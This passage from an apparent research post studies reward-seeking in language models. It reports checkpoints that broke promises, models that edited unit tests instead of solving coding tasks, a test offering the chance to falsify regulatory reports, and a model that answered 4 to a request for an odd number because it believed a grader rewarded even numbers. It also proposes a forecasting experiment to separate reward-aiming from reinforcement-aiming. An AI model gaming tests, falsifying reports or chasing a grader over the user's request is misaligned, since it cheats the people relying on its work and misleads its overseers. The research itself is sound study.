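In the promise-keeping test, the copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, close to the checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. The difference between the two copies therefore came from the one that believed honesty would score well, which broke its promise only 9% of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

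The method was checked on models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The average gap on one style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for another based on Kimi K2.5.

Seeking reward differs from cheating on tests, however. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a model that leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch any tampering. This model seeks reward without doing anything its developers would object to. Reward-seeking can also lead a model to go against a user's request. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a checkpoint for a random odd number, but it answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded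 even numbers.

The upward trend comes from a single training run. The replication by vigji in December 2026, which failed, used Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The failure could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. It could also be due to the documents used, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous.

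None of these experiments separates reward from reinforcement. The documents described which behaviour scores well, and a reinforcement-aiming policy would normally expect that behaviour to be reinforced most. It would therefore make the same choices as a reward-aiming policy. The experiments also count a model as reward-seeking if it wants approval only as a means to something else. In the experiment with suggested answers, correctness determined both the reward and the sign of the update weight.

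### A test that would separate them

The forecasting example could supply the missing contrast. Researchers would train copies of a checkpoint on invented documents about how forecasting models learn. The documents for two of the copies would give the same reward, minus the squared error, so that honest forecasts score best on average. One copy's documents would describe training that divides by the group's spread and therefore strengthens overconfident forecasts. The other's would describe training that only subtracts the mean and strengthens honest forecasts.

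A third copy would serve as a control. Its documents would describe a reward equal to minus the absolute error, with only the mean subtracted from it. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 100% gets an average reward of −0.30 and an honest forecast of 70% gets −0.42, so a policy with either aim should forecast 100%. The table shows what each kind of policy should forecast if it believes the chance is 70%.

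| Policy | Squared error, divided by the spread | Squared error, mean subtracted only | Absolute error, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-aiming | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Reinforcement-aiming | Well above 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Habit of honest forecasting | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first two columns differ only for a policy that aims at reinforcement. The third shows whether the model acts on beliefs about its training at all. If the model forecast 70% in every column, the researchers could not tell whether it was forecasting out of habit or had not come to believe the documents.

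The first set of documents mentions overconfidence more favourably than the second, and that difference alone might affect the forecasts. The earlier test based on answer length would help rule this out. In that test, some copies get documents saying that training divides by length, and others get documents saying that the divisor is constant.

To test whether training favours such a policy, researchers could repeat the measurement on successive checkpoints from two runs that differ only in whether they divide by the spread. If Mallen's fourth step is right, the gap between the first two columns should grow in the run with the division and stay near zero in the other. If the model trained with the division became overconfident regardless of how the documents described the update, training would have produced a habit of overconfidence rather than a policy that aims at reinforcement.
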